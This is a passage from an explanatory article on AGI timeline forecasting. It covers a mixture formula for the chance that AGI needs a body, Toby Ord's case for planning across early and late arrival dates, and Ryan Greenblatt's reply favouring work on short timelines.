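The mixture formula puts a limit on the reduction:

P(AGI by *t*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × P(AGI by *t* | not needed)

If the probability *p* that AGI needs a body is 30 percent, this possibility can't reduce the chance of early AGI by more than 30 percent, however long a body takes to develop. Moving AGI's arrival in the slow case from 2080 to 2180 makes the forecast's tail much longer but doesn't change the chance of AGI by 2030.

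If the possibility of a long wait leads people to put off preparing, the expected harm from early AGI could fall by even less than its probability. Ord told Wiblin that even if AI may well take a long time, the possibility that it comes soon is almost as worrying. His median is 12 years away, but he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

### Planning for early and late dates

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of dates. In the Forethought essay, he compares a government minister who picks the most convenient date to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, because certainty will probably come too late for people to prepare.

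Ord wants governments to do much more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus too heavily on the next few years. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, other companies may be in the lead, China may have a strong chip industry, and the public may feel very differently about AI. Plans that depend on today's politics could be useless by then. Ord told Wiblin that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if only two years remained, but could be the most important project of all if there were ten.

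Ord also defends slow projects such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. Work on AI risk is also worth more now, while few people do it, which counts against slow projects. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for both effects. He would like people to specialise so that together they cover early and late dates.

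Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of the essay, including that forecasts should be broad, but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. He thought work aimed at early AI achieves more because fewer people do it, the world will have changed less by the time AI arrives, and early arrival is more dangerous. He also expected this work to remain useful if AI came late, whereas work designed for late dates would help less if AI came early.

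Greenblatt's dates are also earlier than Ord's. In the reply, he gave roughly a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 percent within five. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a bit below 30.

If work loses its value once the deadline passes, a five-year project must be 1.25 times as valuable as one that produces results immediately to be worth choosing on Ord's figures, and twice as valuable on Greenblatt's. The second number is slightly too high, because research should be automated before transformative AI arrives. But good slow projects can easily be several times as valuable as the alternatives, so the dispute depends less on the dates than on whether Greenblatt is right that preparing for early AI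 achieves more and remains useful if AI comes later.

He was least sure about work that aims to make the future go very well rather than to prevent disaster. That work might achieve more if AI comes late. Another reader doubted his view that planning for early AI does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies have used the prospect of early AGI to justify racing to build it.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI needs a body matters most for long projects. In the worked example, it raises a five-year project's chance of finishing before AGI from 57 to 67 percent. For a 20-year project, such as building a new scientific field, it nearly doubles the chance, from 11 to 22 percent.
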